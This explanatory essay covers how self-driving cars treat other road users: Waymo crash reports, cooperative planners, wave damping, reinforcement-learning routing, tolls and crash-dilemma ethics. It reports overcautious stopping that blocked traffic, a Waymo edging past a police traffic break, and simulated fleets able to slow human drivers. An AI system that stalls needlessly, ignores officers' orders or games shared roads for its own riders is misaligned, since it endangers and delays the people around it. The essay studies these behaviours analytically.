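Crash reports suggest that the cars still erred on the side of caution. For Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), a journalist read Waymo's reports on 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that injured someone or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In 12, a vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from a different direction, and in another 12, someone crashed into a moving one. In two, nothing touched the Waymo, and in the last four the fault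 was mixed or unclear.

The details of the 48 rear-end crashes do not support blaming them on timid driving. Half happened while the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light, where any driver has to stop. Only six happened while it was yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle, in what was probably more than 100 million miles of driving. A car that rarely runs into anything will also have a high share of rear-end crashes, because its remaining crashes mostly result from other people's mistakes.

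The evidence of too much caution comes from a few individual cases. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not cleared for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane just past the entrance ramp. Over the next two minutes, four vehicles got around it, but a fifth collided with a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. In Miami, according to a passenger, a Waymo reached the edge of its service area and stopped across a highway on-ramp for 45 minutes until a tow truck removed it. Several drivers had to swerve, but nobody crashed, so an incident like that doesn't appear in crash statistics.

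A crash in January 2026 may point the other way. A Waymo hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica during drop-off time. The company says the car braked from 17 mph to 6 mph before the impact, faster than a human could have, but a driver who knew the school might already have been going more slowly. Making cars more assertive in general would not have prevented this crash, nor would making them more cautious have prevented the one on US 101. In both cases, the car needed to adapt its driving better to the place. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith suggested a useful test to Understanding AI for a Waymo that stops where stopping is illegal: "would a taxi stop here?"

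### When several cars meet

Yielding becomes harder when several cars reach an intersection together. Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cooperative Driving in Mixed-Traffic*, tested a commercial company's driving software at a Chinese test site, with two automated cars and one car driven by an experienced human. All three accelerated for about eight seconds, braked abruptly when they got close, and stopped. The human soon drove off, but the automated cars stayed stopped until their safety drivers intervened, about 24 and 35 seconds into the test.

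Fang and colleagues' planner chooses actions for a group of cars. Each car's score has a private part, which measures its progress and comfort, and a part shared with each of the other cars, which measures the time gap between the two reaching the point where their paths cross. The planner adds up the private parts and counts each shared part once. When one car changes its plan, this total rises or falls with that car's score, so when the total is as high as it can be, no car can do better by changing its plan alone. Game theorists call this a potential game. It suits traffic because the plan doesn't depend on any car acting against its own interest.

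The planner also estimates how much each driver cares about speed and safety, and updates the estimate when a driver does something unexpected. In one demonstration, it planned for an automated car to go early, but a simulated human driver kept accelerating. The planner reclassified that driver as aggressive and slowed the automated car.

In simulations where 37.5% to 87.5% of the cars were automated, the planner had collisions in at most 1% of trials, compared with 1% to 23% for six other methods. The human drivers were simulated with mathematical models in which drivers choose by weighing rewards, which probably favours a planner that represents people the same way.

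The field tests used two or three real automated cars, and most of the human-driven cars were simulated. A driver in one real car received suggested speeds from the planner, began to accelerate anyway, then saw how fast the others were approaching and followed the suggestion. The method also needs every vehicle to transmit its accurate position and speed by radio, which ordinary cars don't do. The tests show that the planner can run on real cars, but they provide little evidence of how it would handle a street full of unfamiliar drivers.

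### Misreading a police car

On 6 November 2026, California Highway Patrol officers ran a traffic break on Interstate 280 near San Francisco, slowing the traffic behind their patrol cars so they could clear debris from the road. A driverless Waymo tried to get past. Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* reports that several officers used their vehicles to block it. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes a passenger's video that shows the car edging towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitating. One patrol car swerved into the gap, and the Waymo dropped back into line.

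Waymo had not explained the car's behaviour when these reports appeared, so the cause could be anything from a failure to recognise the patrol cars to a missing rule about what they were doing. Edging towards a gap and waiting to see what happens is a sensible way to merge, and Sadigh's planner did much the same at intersections. It was wrong here because the officers were using their driving to give an order, not to negotiate over who should go first.

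Estimating the officers' social value orientation would not have helped. A patrol car that swerves to block a gap looks extremely competitive, and a planner might treat its driver as someone to avoid or outmanoeuvre, but people see at once that the officer is protecting whoever is picking up the debris. An automated car therefore has to recognise what kind of encounter it is in before it can sensibly weigh its own time against anyone else's.

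California's freeway ban came five days later, after this incident and the one at the construction closure. In both cases, people had temporarily changed how a road worked, and the cars kept driving as if nothing had changed.

### What approval tests measure

A regulator could in principle catch such failures before the cars reach the road, but it would need a test for them. SWOV, the Dutch institute for road safety research, found that automated driving systems do not yet have to show that they can drive in a socially aware way, for example by yielding to others or anticipating unpredictable moves, according to a summary by eDriving, a driver-safety company. The researchers said that simulations, road trials and monitoring after approval are all poorly suited to revealing these flaws, partly because many systems rely on reports made after something has gone wrong.

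*Safe AV-human interaction*, from the Dutch research institute TNO, notes that the rules require "responsible, predictable, and conflict-avoiding behaviour", but it is difficult to turn those words into something an engineer can measure. Crashes are much easier to define. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping, includes models of a competent and careful driver to help determine whether a human could have prevented a particular crash. It is harder to specify how long such a driver would wait before pulling out, or how often they would let someone in.

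In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran open-source driverless software through 14 kinds of simulated encounter and classed its behaviour on a five-step scale from aggressive to ultra-conservative. The software passed six of the 14. It was overcautious in most of those six, overreacting, for example, in about four out of five cases where another car cut in. The test recorded this overcaution but did not count it as a failure, because only collisions counted.

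The software's caution didn't reliably prevent crashes either. When turning left across oncoming traffic, it was ultra-conservative in two-thirds of runs, yet it crashed in about 3% of cases. It also crashed in 79% of cases where a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the software may not match commercial systems such as Waymo's.

A test of social driving could add measures from the experiments with human drivers, such as how often a car takes someone else's turn, how long it waits after others have let it go first, and how often it confuses people. The test would need human participants or realistic models of them, because a recorded driver can't respond to what the car does. SWOV's researchers recommend better driving simulators for this reason.

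Regulators would also have to choose whose expectations to test. Dong, van Arem and Farah (2025), in *Toward developing socially compliant automated vehicles*, define socially compliant driving partly as following local driving cultures and informal rules, and report that research on how these differ between places is still limited. A car that lets an oncoming driver turn left first when the light goes green would fit in well in Pittsburgh, but in a city without that custom, the driver behind might not expect it to wait.

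## Does traffic flow better or worse when machines choose speeds and routes?

A self-driving car can drive considerately around everyone it meets and still make traffic worse for others. Its speed affects cars far behind it, and its route adds to the congestion on every road it takes. If automation also leads people to take trips they would otherwise skip, those trips add traffic.

### One steady car in a ring of traffic

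Traffic jams can form without an accident or a bottleneck. In dense traffic, one driver slows slightly. The driver behind reacts a moment later, when the gap has shrunk, and has to brake harder. The next driver brakes harder still, and so on until a car stops. Cars at the front of the jam then drive off while others arrive at the back, so the jam moves backwards along the road. Engineers call this a stop-and-go wave.

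Drivers keep a stop-and-go wave going by speeding up as soon as the car ahead pulls away, then braking again at the next stop. A car that holds the average speed covers the same distance in the same time. Suppose the car ahead alternates between 20 seconds at 5 metres per second and 20 seconds at 15. A car that follows at a steady 10 metres per second falls 100 metres further back during each fast spell and makes up that distance during each slow one. The drivers behind it are following a car that never changes speed, so the wave ends there.

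*Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (Stern, Cui and colleagues, 2017) describes a test of this on a circular single-lane track 260 metres long, with 21 cars in two runs and 22 in another. The drivers were told to imagine rush hour and to catch up whenever a gap opened. The track had no junctions or lane changes, but a stop-and-go wave formed every time. One car then began to hold a steady speed, slowing only when it got too close to the car ahead. The table shows the change across all the cars, from the period when the wave first appeared to the best period with the steady car.

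| Who held the steady speed | Fuel use | Hard braking | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, at a speed the researchers chose | −42.5% | −98.6% | +14.1% |
| A trained human driver | −22.1% | −76.2% | +9.8% |
| Software that estimated the average speed itself | −28.1% | −74.4% | −2.5% |

In the first run, the best speed setting was 7.5 metres per second, almost exactly the average speed of the traffic. When the researchers raised it to 8, the car kept catching up with the one ahead and having to slow down, and the wave came back.

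The increase in cars per hour is less convincing than the reductions in fuel use and braking. The highest figure of the first run, 2,133 cars an hour, came after the researchers had switched off the control, when the wave was returning. The drivers may have gone faster because they were getting used to the track.

The software controlled only the car's speed while a person steered. That is Level 1 automation on the SAE scale, although *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023), a review of such methods, describes the car as Level 2. A trained driver could also control the speed this way, but needed an observer to calculate the average speed of the previous lap. Software can repeat that calculation for hours, while a person may get bored or impatient.

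### Who pays for the gap?

Drivers on a motorway can move into gaps in other lanes. Researchers tested wave damping under these conditions from 14 to 18 November 2022 by putting 100 Nissan Rogues with experimental cruise control on Interstate 24 near Nashville, according to Vanderbilt University's *AI-powered cruise control system may pave the way to fuel efficiency*. Sensors along the road recorded the surrounding traffic. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) reports that a single controlled car in one of the four lanes reduced swings in speed and differences in speed between vehicles. This is good evidence that damping can work despite lane changes, but smoother speeds alone don't show how much fuel or time people saved.

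Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues (2026), in *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing*, list a 12% to 16% cut in carbon dioxide emissions for a field test with several controlled cars, apparently this one. They also used nine weeks of weekday rush-hour data to estimate what smoothing could achieve on the same motorway. For each reconstructed car journey, they calculated a smoother one that took the same time and never fell more than 0.1 miles (160 metres) behind the original. Passenger cars would emit 9.8% to 14.1% less carbon dioxide, depending on the lane, and trucks would save about twice as much. The ring-road figure of 42.5% is a poor guide to real traffic because waves are about ten times as frequent on such tracks as on real roads.

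Ji and colleagues' calculation fixes the travel time, so the saving it describes is in fuel, not time. It also assumes that other drivers stay out of the gap. Some damping methods need a gap of up to 320 metres, and in earlier field experiments other cars moved into it while impatient drivers behind tailgated.

Damping stop-and-go waves is a public good, because people benefit whether or not they contribute. If all 21 cars on the ring saved the same amount of fuel, the car that damped the waves received about a twentieth of the benefit. It gave up almost nothing because nobody could overtake it. On a motorway, other cars can move into the gap ahead of the steady car. Each one sets it back by about two seconds, the time a vehicle normally takes up in a lane, and the steady car must then slow again to reopen the gap. If 20 cars do this, its passenger arrives about 40 seconds late, while the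 drivers who moved in gain a place and everyone behind has a smoother journey.

The passenger also gets a smoother journey, and someone who is reading may be willing to give up 40 seconds for it. But a buyer who compares journey times may prefer a car that closes the gap, especially since some drivers already seem to cut in closer to cautious automated cars. The manufacturer also has little incentive to make its cars leave the gap. If they make up 2% of the traffic, its customers receive about 2% of the benefit that spreads to other vehicles. Regulators can avoid the problem with a temporary speed limit in every lane, because then all drivers have to slow down, not only those who volunteer.

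### Two roads to the same town

Route choice can produce a similar conflict. Suppose two roads connect a suburb to a town. Road A always takes 60 minutes. Road B takes 60 minutes multiplied by the share of cars on it, so it takes 60 minutes if everyone uses it and 30 if half do.

| Share of cars on B | Time on A | Time on B | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60 min | 60 min | 60 min |
| 75% | 60 min | 45 min | 48.75 min |
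| 50% | 60 min | 30 min | 45 min |
| 25% | 60 min | 15 min | 48.75 min |

Road B is never slower than road A, so drivers who care only about their own time all take B and spend 60 minutes on it. Traffic engineers call this a user equilibrium, because no driver can save time by changing route alone. Average travel time is lowest when the cars split evenly, which is the system optimum. That split doesn't last if people choose for themselves, because each driver on A could save almost half an hour by switching to B, though the saving disappears once they have all switched.

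If half the cars are automated and a city tells their software to take route A, human drivers all take route B and arrive in 30 minutes, while riders in the automated cars still take 60. This makes the average travel time as short as possible, but human drivers get the entire gain. Riders who noticed this would have a good reason to start driving themselves.

If a single company runs all the automated cars and wants the shortest average time for its own passengers, it will send half of them down each road. B then carries 75% of all traffic and takes 45 minutes. The company's passengers average 52.5 minutes, and human drivers take 45. If individuals owned the automated cars, each would choose B, and the trip would again take 60 minutes. A company with a large fleet does better because it considers the delays its cars cause each other, but it falls short of the optimum because it ignores the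 delays they cause everyone else.

Economists measure those delays by marginal cost, the extra travel time that one car imposes on all the others. A car on A delays nobody, but each additional car on B slows every other car there slightly. In this example, those small delays add up to the car's own travel time. When everyone uses B, each driver therefore travels for 60 minutes and adds a total of 60 minutes to the other drivers' trips.

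### Cars that learn their own routes

Real cities have too many routes for such a neat calculation, so future fleets may find good routes by reinforcement learning, in which software tries different options and increasingly picks the ones that score well. A group at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków has simulated how this might affect traffic.

Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions*, began with 22 human drivers and two routes. Traffic on the shorter route had to give way where the two met, but when everyone took it, they averaged 53.1 seconds and nobody could do better. The researchers then replaced some drivers with cars that tried to minimise their own travel time. One car learning alone quickly found the best route. When ten learned at once, each faced traffic that kept changing because the other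 nine were also experimenting. With five of the seven learning methods, the cars never settled, and the average for all 22 vehicles rose to between 67 and 72 seconds. With the other two, they settled only after thousands of simulated days. When human drivers could also change routes, even those two methods left most traffic on the slower route, with averages of 70 and 72 seconds.

This failure was a coordination problem rather than a result of selfishness, because the best route for each car was also the best for everyone. A company would avoid much of it by training its cars in a simulator first, but Psarou and colleagues argue that simulators still represent human route choices too crudely. The network is also tiny, and automated cars made up nearly half of its traffic.

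The group's remedy was to make each car's score include the harm it does to others:

score = −(own travel time) − β × (marginal cost)

The researchers calculate a car's marginal cost by simulating the same day again without that car and adding up the changes in every other vehicle's travel time. The parameter β sets how much weight the car gives this total, from zero, where it considers only its own passenger's time, to one, where a minute of a stranger's time counts as much as a minute of its passenger's.

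Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima*, tested this on the two-route network with a very high β of 200. Average travel times fell from 62–66 seconds to 57–59 for the automated cars and from 64–70 to 51–52 for the human drivers. The marginal cost helped the cars learn there, since no car had to sacrifice anything once it had found the best route. On the real street map of Saint-Arnoult, where individual and collective interests do differ, the gain almost vanished, with total travel time falling by about 5 seconds out of 27,494 when ten of the 111 vehicles were automated.

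In October 2026, *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (Psarou, Rams and colleagues, 2026) reported a larger test, which simulated 1,035 vehicles on the street network of Ingolstadt, Germany. Human drivers learned their routes over 300 simulated days. Then 40% of them switched to automated cars, which trained for another 10,000 simulated days. The table compares average travel times after that training with those before the switch.

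| How the automated cars chose routes | Human drivers | Automated cars | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfishly (β = 0) | +1.7% | −3.7% | −0.5% |
| With some weight on others (β = 0.1) | +1.1% | −3.8% | −0.9% |
| With more weight on others (β = 0.2) | About +1.0% | About −2.5% | About −0.4% |

Selfish routing made traffic slightly faster overall but slowed the people still driving. Their loss is small, since 1.7% of a ten-minute trip is 10 seconds and 1.1% is just under 7. Psarou and colleagues also say that the automated cars did better when β was 0.1, but the improvement is 0.05 percentage points, while results for these cars varied by about 0.7 points between runs. The benefit to human drivers is clearer, at 0.6 points against a variation of about 0.2. The simulated human drivers could not change their routes in response to the automated cars, so the long-run effect might be larger or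 smaller.

### Why more weight on others can backfire

The two-road example shows that cars can give too much weight to the delay they cause others. If all the cars are automated, each compares 60 minutes on A with its time on B plus β times the delay it would cause others there. Traffic settles when the two are equal, which happens when the share of cars on B is 1/(1 + β). With β at 0 everyone takes B, and with β at 1 the cars split evenly, which is the optimum. With β at 3 only a quarter take B, and the average travel time rises again to 48.75 minutes because too many cars take the 60-minute road to spare others a much smaller delay.

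Excessive generosity can't explain the Ingolstadt result, though, because performance fell at β = 0.2, far below 1. More likely, the cars learned badly. The marginal cost adds up changes in the travel times of about a thousand other vehicles, and removing one car from a busy simulation can change many of those times by chance, for instance when another car just misses a green light. A larger β amplifies this noise along with the useful information.

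An earlier simulation study by the same group had similar results. In *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025), 377 of 1,200 simulated drivers in the Hungarian town of Csömör switched to automated cars. The researchers gave the cars a different goal in each simulation.

| Goal of the automated cars | Automated cars' travel time | Human drivers' travel time | Everyone's travel time |
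|---|---|---|---|
| Shorten their own trips | −4.6% | +0.7% | −1.0% |
| Shorten their own and everyone's trips equally | −4.2% | +0.7% | −0.9% |
| Shorten everyone's trips | +23.1% | −0.3% | +7.1% |
| Lengthen human drivers' trips | +36.3% | +5.4% | +15.1% |

Cars that really minimised everyone's travel time could never do worse overall than selfish ones, because they could always copy the selfish cars' routes. The altruistic cars failed because one car among 1,200 barely changes the average, so the score gave each car almost no information about whether its own choice had helped. Marginal cost is a better signal because it isolates each car's effect. The last row suggests that a fleet could deliberately slow human drivers down, but only by wasting much more of its own passengers' time.

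The benefit of automated routing may also shrink as more people use it. In *RouteRL*'s simulation of Manhattan (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025), automated cars arrived sooner than human drivers whatever goal the cars had, but their lead narrowed when their share rose from 12.5% to 20%.

Calculating marginal costs for every car in Ingolstadt took more than four million extra simulations. Applying them to only the 40% of automated cars with the most influence on traffic preserved about two-thirds of the benefit to human drivers. When they were applied to only the most influential 10%, those cars' trips were 0.2% longer than before automation, while the other automated cars' trips were 4.2% shorter. Some of that difference may come from where the influential cars were going.

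### Taking turns on the fast road

People can share the burden of the slow road by taking turns on it. In *Alternating cooperation strategies in a Route Choice Game* (2008), Stark, Helbing and colleagues had 24 pairs of people who could not communicate choose between a motorway and a side road at least 300 times.

| Your points if... | The other takes the motorway | The other takes the side road |
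|---|---|---|
| **You take the motorway** | 0 | 300 |
| **You take the side road** | −100 | −200 |

The motorway is the better choice whatever the other player does, so two selfish players both take it and score nothing. If the players choose different roads, they average 100 points, but the one on the side road loses 100. Most people began by choosing the motorway. Eventually, 17 of the 24 pairs settled into taking turns on it, which gave each player an average of 100 points a round.

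The players had to discover the pattern as well as be willing to follow it. Stark and colleagues calculated how long it would take to find by chance. If each player changes route in one round out of five, a pair will swap roads in the same round about once in 50 rounds. Four players need about 1,700 rounds before two of them swap with the other two. In practice, 7 of the 12 groups of four learned to alternate, and these were the only groups in which all four people had already learned to do so in pairs.

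Thousands of commuters who don't know each other are very unlikely to find such a pattern, but software could easily arrange it, since a fleet that records who took the slow road on Monday can give them the fast one on Tuesday. If one fleet ran every car in the two-road example, each rider could average 45 minutes. If it ran only half the cars, it could rotate its own passengers, but human drivers would never take their turn on A.

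Fairness also influences whether people choose an automated car. In *Mode choice between autonomous vehicles and manually-driven vehicles* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2022), 180 students in Tianjin played a game in groups of 15. In each of 60 to 80 rounds, players chose between driving their own car and taking an automated taxi. The taxi cost more, but the researchers assumed that each one eased congestion for everybody. Total cost was lowest when 12 of the 15 took taxis, but only 9 or 10 would do so if players considered only their own costs.

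| What players saw after each round | Average taxis, no reward | Average taxis, with reward |
|---|---|---|
| Only the cost of their own choice | 8.5 | 10.2 |
| The cost of both choices | 7.0 | 10.6 |

Without a reward, showing people both costs made them less cooperative, because they could see that those who drove themselves were paying less. Many preferred to give up some of their own money rather than fall behind. A reward for regular taxi users reversed this effect. It cost about 77 to 79 tokens a round and lowered the group's total costs by 102 tokens when players saw one cost and by 227 when they saw both. A real subsidy would save more than it cost only if automated taxis eased congestion, which was an assumption built into the game, and if people didn't respond by travelling more.

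### More trips, and trips with nobody inside

The Kraków simulations also leave out the extra travel that automation could encourage, because every simulated vehicle makes the same trip at the same time each day. People who can read or sleep on the way mind a long journey less, and a self-driving car can run errands alone. Zhang and colleagues assumed that an hour in an automated taxi feels like 48 minutes of driving. At that rate, a commuter who tolerates an hour's drive would accept a 75-minute ride.

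In *Projecting travelers into a world of self-driving vehicles*, Harb, Xiao and colleagues (2018) gave 13 people in the San Francisco Bay Area a free chauffeur for up to 60 hours in one week, to imitate owning a self-driving car. Participants could send the chauffeur out without them, for instance to collect a child or some shopping. Their cars travelled 83% farther than in an ordinary week, and the increase included longer trips, more evening trips and trips with no participant on board.

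Thirteen people is a tiny sample, and having a free chauffeur for only a week encourages people to use the service as much as they can. A larger study by Harb's team, with 43 households in the Sacramento area, found a smaller increase in driving, about 60%. More than half of that increase came from trips the chauffeur made with no one from the household in the car. People with their own driverless cars would pay for electricity and wear, and the novelty would fade, so the lasting increase is probably smaller still. But even a much smaller increase could matter. If wave damping cut fuel use per kilometre by 12%, for example, about 14% more driving would cancel the saving.

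Empty cars are a particular problem because nobody has to sit in them, which is what usually limits driving in traffic. Suppose parking in town costs $4 an hour, while circling slowly costs $1 in electricity and wear. The owner of a driverless car saves $3 an hour by sending it round the block, and everyone else on those streets loses time. A jam even lowers the owner's costs, since a slow car uses less energy. An empty car that minimises its owner's costs is therefore worse for traffic than the selfish cars in the simulations, which were set to arrive quickly.

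Robotaxis avoid some empty driving because they can go straight to another passenger and need less parking than private cars, but they still drive empty between rides. If each of Waymo's half a million weekly rides involved 2 kilometres without a passenger, its cars would drive a million empty kilometres a week. Whether robotaxis worsen traffic depends on what their passengers would have done otherwise. A ride that replaces a private car trip adds only the empty distance, while one that replaces a bus trip also adds the distance driven with the passenger.

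### Charging for delay or directing the fleet

Economists have long proposed marginal cost pricing, which charges each driver a toll equal to the value of the delay their car causes everyone else. On the two roads, the right toll for B is what people would pay to save 30 minutes. Half the drivers then take B, where they spend 30 minutes and pay a toll worth another 30, and half take A for 60 minutes. Nobody gains by switching, and the average travel time falls from 60 minutes to 45.

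Yet the toll alone makes no driver better off. Drivers on B save half an hour but pay a toll that cancels the benefit, and drivers on A still take an hour. The whole gain is in the toll revenue, which is worth 15 minutes per driver. Everyone comes out ahead if the city shares the money equally, but drivers gain nothing if the city wastes it. Voters who don't trust the city to spend the revenue well may therefore have good reason to oppose an efficient toll. People also differ in how much they would pay to save half an hour, so in practice richer drivers would tend to get the fast road.

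Even half the correct toll on B would leave 75% of cars there and achieve three-quarters of the possible saving. But that result depends on the shape of the network. In their paper on Saint-Arnoult, Psarou and colleagues cite research in which tolls based on underestimates of the marginal cost left traffic about as slow as no tolls.

Tolls suit automated traffic because they apply equally to empty and full cars, and because software can compare prices on every possible route, which a hurried driver can't. A road agency could also pay for useful driving, such as holding a steady speed through a traffic wave. Damping waves would then no longer depend on passengers' patience, but the agency would have to check that the cars were doing it.

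A city could instead control fleets directly, by telling companies which routes to use or by limiting how many cars they run and how far those cars drive empty. Limits on empty driving are fairly easy to enforce because a robotaxi company already knows when its cars have passengers. Routes are harder to control. If a city sends robotaxis down the slow road so that private cars can use the fast one, passengers may go back to private cars, leaving the city with fewer cars it can direct. The city could use tolls from the fast road to pay robotaxi passengers for the detour. Central routing would also require the city or its contractor to know where everyone is going, which Psarou and colleagues raise as a privacy concern in their 2025 study of the two-route network.

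Robotaxi rules also miss most automated driving, because supervised private cars are far more common. A charge per kilometre, higher on busy roads and higher again for empty cars, would cover both robotaxis and private cars. It would require a record of distance and occupancy, but a device in the car could add up the bill and send the city only the total, so the city would not need to know people's destinations.

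## Who should set how a car treats other people?

A toll can make a car take account of the delay it causes other people, but the danger that every moving car creates is harder to price. When software drives, somebody has to decide in advance how much risk strangers should bear so that the passenger is safer or arrives sooner. That could be the car's owner, its manufacturer or the state. Researchers first debated this through the extreme case of a crash in which somebody is bound to get hurt, and regulators are now debating the everyday question of how far above the speed limit a car may drive.

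### The crash dilemma

Five pedestrians step in front of an automated car in a tunnel, too close for it to stop. It can either hit them or swerve into the wall and injure its passenger.

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan asked 1,928 people about such choices in six online surveys for *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016). In one survey, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, approval averaged only 23% when the sacrifice would save a single pedestrian, so respondents were considering how many lives would be saved, not simply siding with pedestrians.

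On a scale from 0 to 100, respondents' median likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice its passengers to save more people was 19, compared with 50 for one that would always protect them. Respondents also disliked the idea of a law requiring cars to save the greater number. Their median likelihood of buying an automated car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it.

In *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021) cite several studies, including one in virtual reality, in which many people chose to save the greater number. But a real crash rarely means certain death for one side and safety for the other, so they asked what people choose when each side faces only a chance of serious injury. Participants programmed a car for the tunnel case alongside three other owners and learned the others' choices afterwards. The other owners were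 really a computer script, and the researchers attached no payoffs to the outcomes.

In the first experiment, with 94 people, the driver and the pedestrians all faced the same risk, which ranged from 10% to 90%. At every level of risk, swerving would injure fewer people on average, because it put one person at risk instead of five. Yet participants became somewhat less willing to swerve as the risk rose.

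A second experiment, with 276 people, varied the two risks separately. The table shows how many serious injuries swerving would prevent on average.

| | Each pedestrian's risk is 10% | Each pedestrian's risk is 50% | Each pedestrian's risk is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Driver's risk is 10%** | 0.4 | 2.4 | 4.4 |
| **Driver's risk is 50%** | 0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| **Driver's risk is 90%** | −0.4 | 1.6 | 3.6 |

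Someone who only wanted to minimize injuries would drive on in the bottom-left case, have no preference in the one above it and swerve in the other seven. With five pedestrians, a rise in their risk changes the expected number of injuries five times as much as an equal rise in the driver's risk. But the driver's risk affected participants' choices at least as much as the pedestrians' risk did. Participants tended to swerve when the driver's risk was low, and swerved less often as it rose.

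In a third experiment, 111 people could set the risk to pedestrians above which their car should swerve. The threshold rose with the driver's risk, but more slowly, which is still compatible with a strong preference for oneself. With five pedestrians at risk, a car that minimised injuries would swerve once each pedestrian's risk passed a fifth of the driver's. An owner who sets the threshold at 40% when their own risk is 50% accepts an average of two injured pedestrians to avoid half an injury to themselves, so they weigh their own safety four times as heavily as a stranger's.

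### Too rare to matter?

Crashes like the one in the tunnel hardly ever happen. A car that has time to compare two sets of victims usually has time to brake, and it won't be able to estimate anyone's chance of injury to the nearest 10%. In most of the Waymo crashes that Understanding AI examined, somebody else ran into the Waymo, so the Waymo had little choice to make. On this view, engineers should work on brakes and sensors and leave dilemmas like the tunnel to philosophers.

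Even ordinary driving distributes risk among road users, a little at a time. Suppose a fleet of automated cars overtakes cyclists 50 million times a year on roads with oncoming lorries. The company can program its cars to pass in the middle of the lane, or half a metre further from the cyclist and closer to the lorries. These numbers are invented, but a real company could estimate its own.

| Where the cars pass | Cyclists hit per year | Lorries hit per year | All collisions |
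|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the lane | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Half a metre further out | 5 | 10 | 15 |

Whoever chooses the passing distance decides whether the danger falls mainly on cyclists or on passengers, even though no car in this fleet ever chooses whom to hit. Software that counts all collisions equally moves the car further from the cyclist. Software that counts hitting a lorry as more than three times as bad as hitting a cyclist keeps the car in the middle. Its engineers could reasonably argue for that weight if lorries were much more dangerous to passengers than cars are to cyclists, but that seems unlikely.

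The tunnel case is therefore useful mainly because it makes the weights visible. It's a poor guide to what the weights should be, since people answer differently when deaths are possible rather than certain. Passing distance is also easier to regulate, because it comes up on millions of trips and a regulator can measure it.

### One setting for every car

Gogoll and Müller argued in *Autonomous Cars: In Favor of a Mandatory Ethics Setting* (2017) that owners who choose how their own cars behave in a crash face a prisoner's dilemma. They proposed that an outside institution should impose the setting that saves the most people.

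To see why, suppose a crash involves one person in a car and five on foot. The car can save either the passenger or the pedestrians, and the others will die. You are equally likely to be any of the six, so your own car's setting matters only if you are the passenger. The table shows your chance of dying.

| Your chance of dying if... | Other cars save the greater number | Other cars protect their occupants |
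|---|---|---|
| **Your car saves the greater number** | 1 in 6 | Certain |
| **Your car protects you** | None | 5 in 6 |

You are safer in a car that puts its occupants first, whatever other owners choose, but if everyone buys one, your chance of dying is five times what it would be if nobody did. So someone who admires self-sacrificing cars but buys a self-protective one isn't necessarily a hypocrite. This doesn't explain why Bonnefon's respondents disliked a law requiring self-sacrificing cars, though, because people in a prisoner's dilemma gain from a rule that binds everyone.

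They may have pictured themselves in the car rather than on the pavement. If you are the occupant in a share q of such crashes and a pedestrian in the rest, your chance of dying is q when every car saves the greater number and 1 − q when every car protects its occupants. A law requiring cars to save the greater number is therefore better for you only if q is below one half. That is true for most people, since there are five pedestrians to each occupant. The law is worse for someone who drives everywhere and seldom walks near traffic, and far better for a child who walks to school. It partly shifts risk from people on foot to people in cars. That can still be right, because it saves more lives and because the people in cars brought the danger with them, but not every owner gains from it.

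De Melo and colleagues doubted that all owners would end up choosing selfish settings without a mandate, and their fourth experiment tested this. Participants swerved into a wall more often when the other drivers did, and less often when the others drove into the pedestrians, but the group did not converge on selfishness. If real owners behaved the same way, considerate settings might remain common as long as owners could see others choosing them, as in a stag hunt. The evidence for this is thin, because nobody in the experiment could be hurt and participants lost nothing by choosing the wall.

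Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan raised a different worry, that a law people dislike could increase deaths by deterring them from buying automated cars. Suppose that every 10 billion miles, human drivers kill 120 people and automated cars that protect their occupants kill 60, and that one crash in that distance forces a choice between killing five pedestrians and killing the passenger. A law requiring cars to save the greater number would reduce the 60 deaths to 56. But buyers deterred by the law would drive themselves, at the higher death rate, so the law saves lives overall only if it deters fewer than one buyer in 16. The surveys suggest a far larger effect, although a survey that describes a passenger's death in detail and then asks about buying the car probably exaggerates it, since few buyers ask a dealer how a car would handle such a crash.

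### A knob for the owner

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor took the opposite side in *The Ethical Knob* (2017). They imagined a control that lets passengers choose how the car behaves in an unavoidable crash. The settings would range from putting other people first, through treating everyone equally, to putting the passengers first. The manufacturer would have to offer the choice and make the car follow it.

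The argument for the knob starts from what people are already allowed to do. A driver who swerves to avoid a lorry and hits a cyclist has saved their own life by harming someone else, but few people would say they should have chosen to die. Some legal systems can excuse a person who harms others to escape sudden death. An engineer who makes the same choice in advance is in no danger, and so has a much weaker excuse. With the knob, the person whose life is at stake makes the decision and is responsible for it.

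However, the knob weakens that excuse. Someone who set the control to "passengers first" in advance cannot plead panic the way a driver with half a second to react can. The knob also returns owners to the prisoner's dilemma, and it gives the decision to whoever holds the controls, who may also be choosing for children in the back seat.

Liability could fix some of this. If we still assume one crash dilemma in 10 billion miles, an owner who drives 10,000 miles a year has a one-in-a-million chance of being in one each year. If courts awarded $10 million for each death and the owner's insurer paid for all five pedestrians, the selfish setting would add about $50 a year to the premium. An owner who values their own life at $10 million would pay only about $10 a year to avoid the risk of dying in such a crash. Most owners would find the considerate setting the better deal, even without a mandate.

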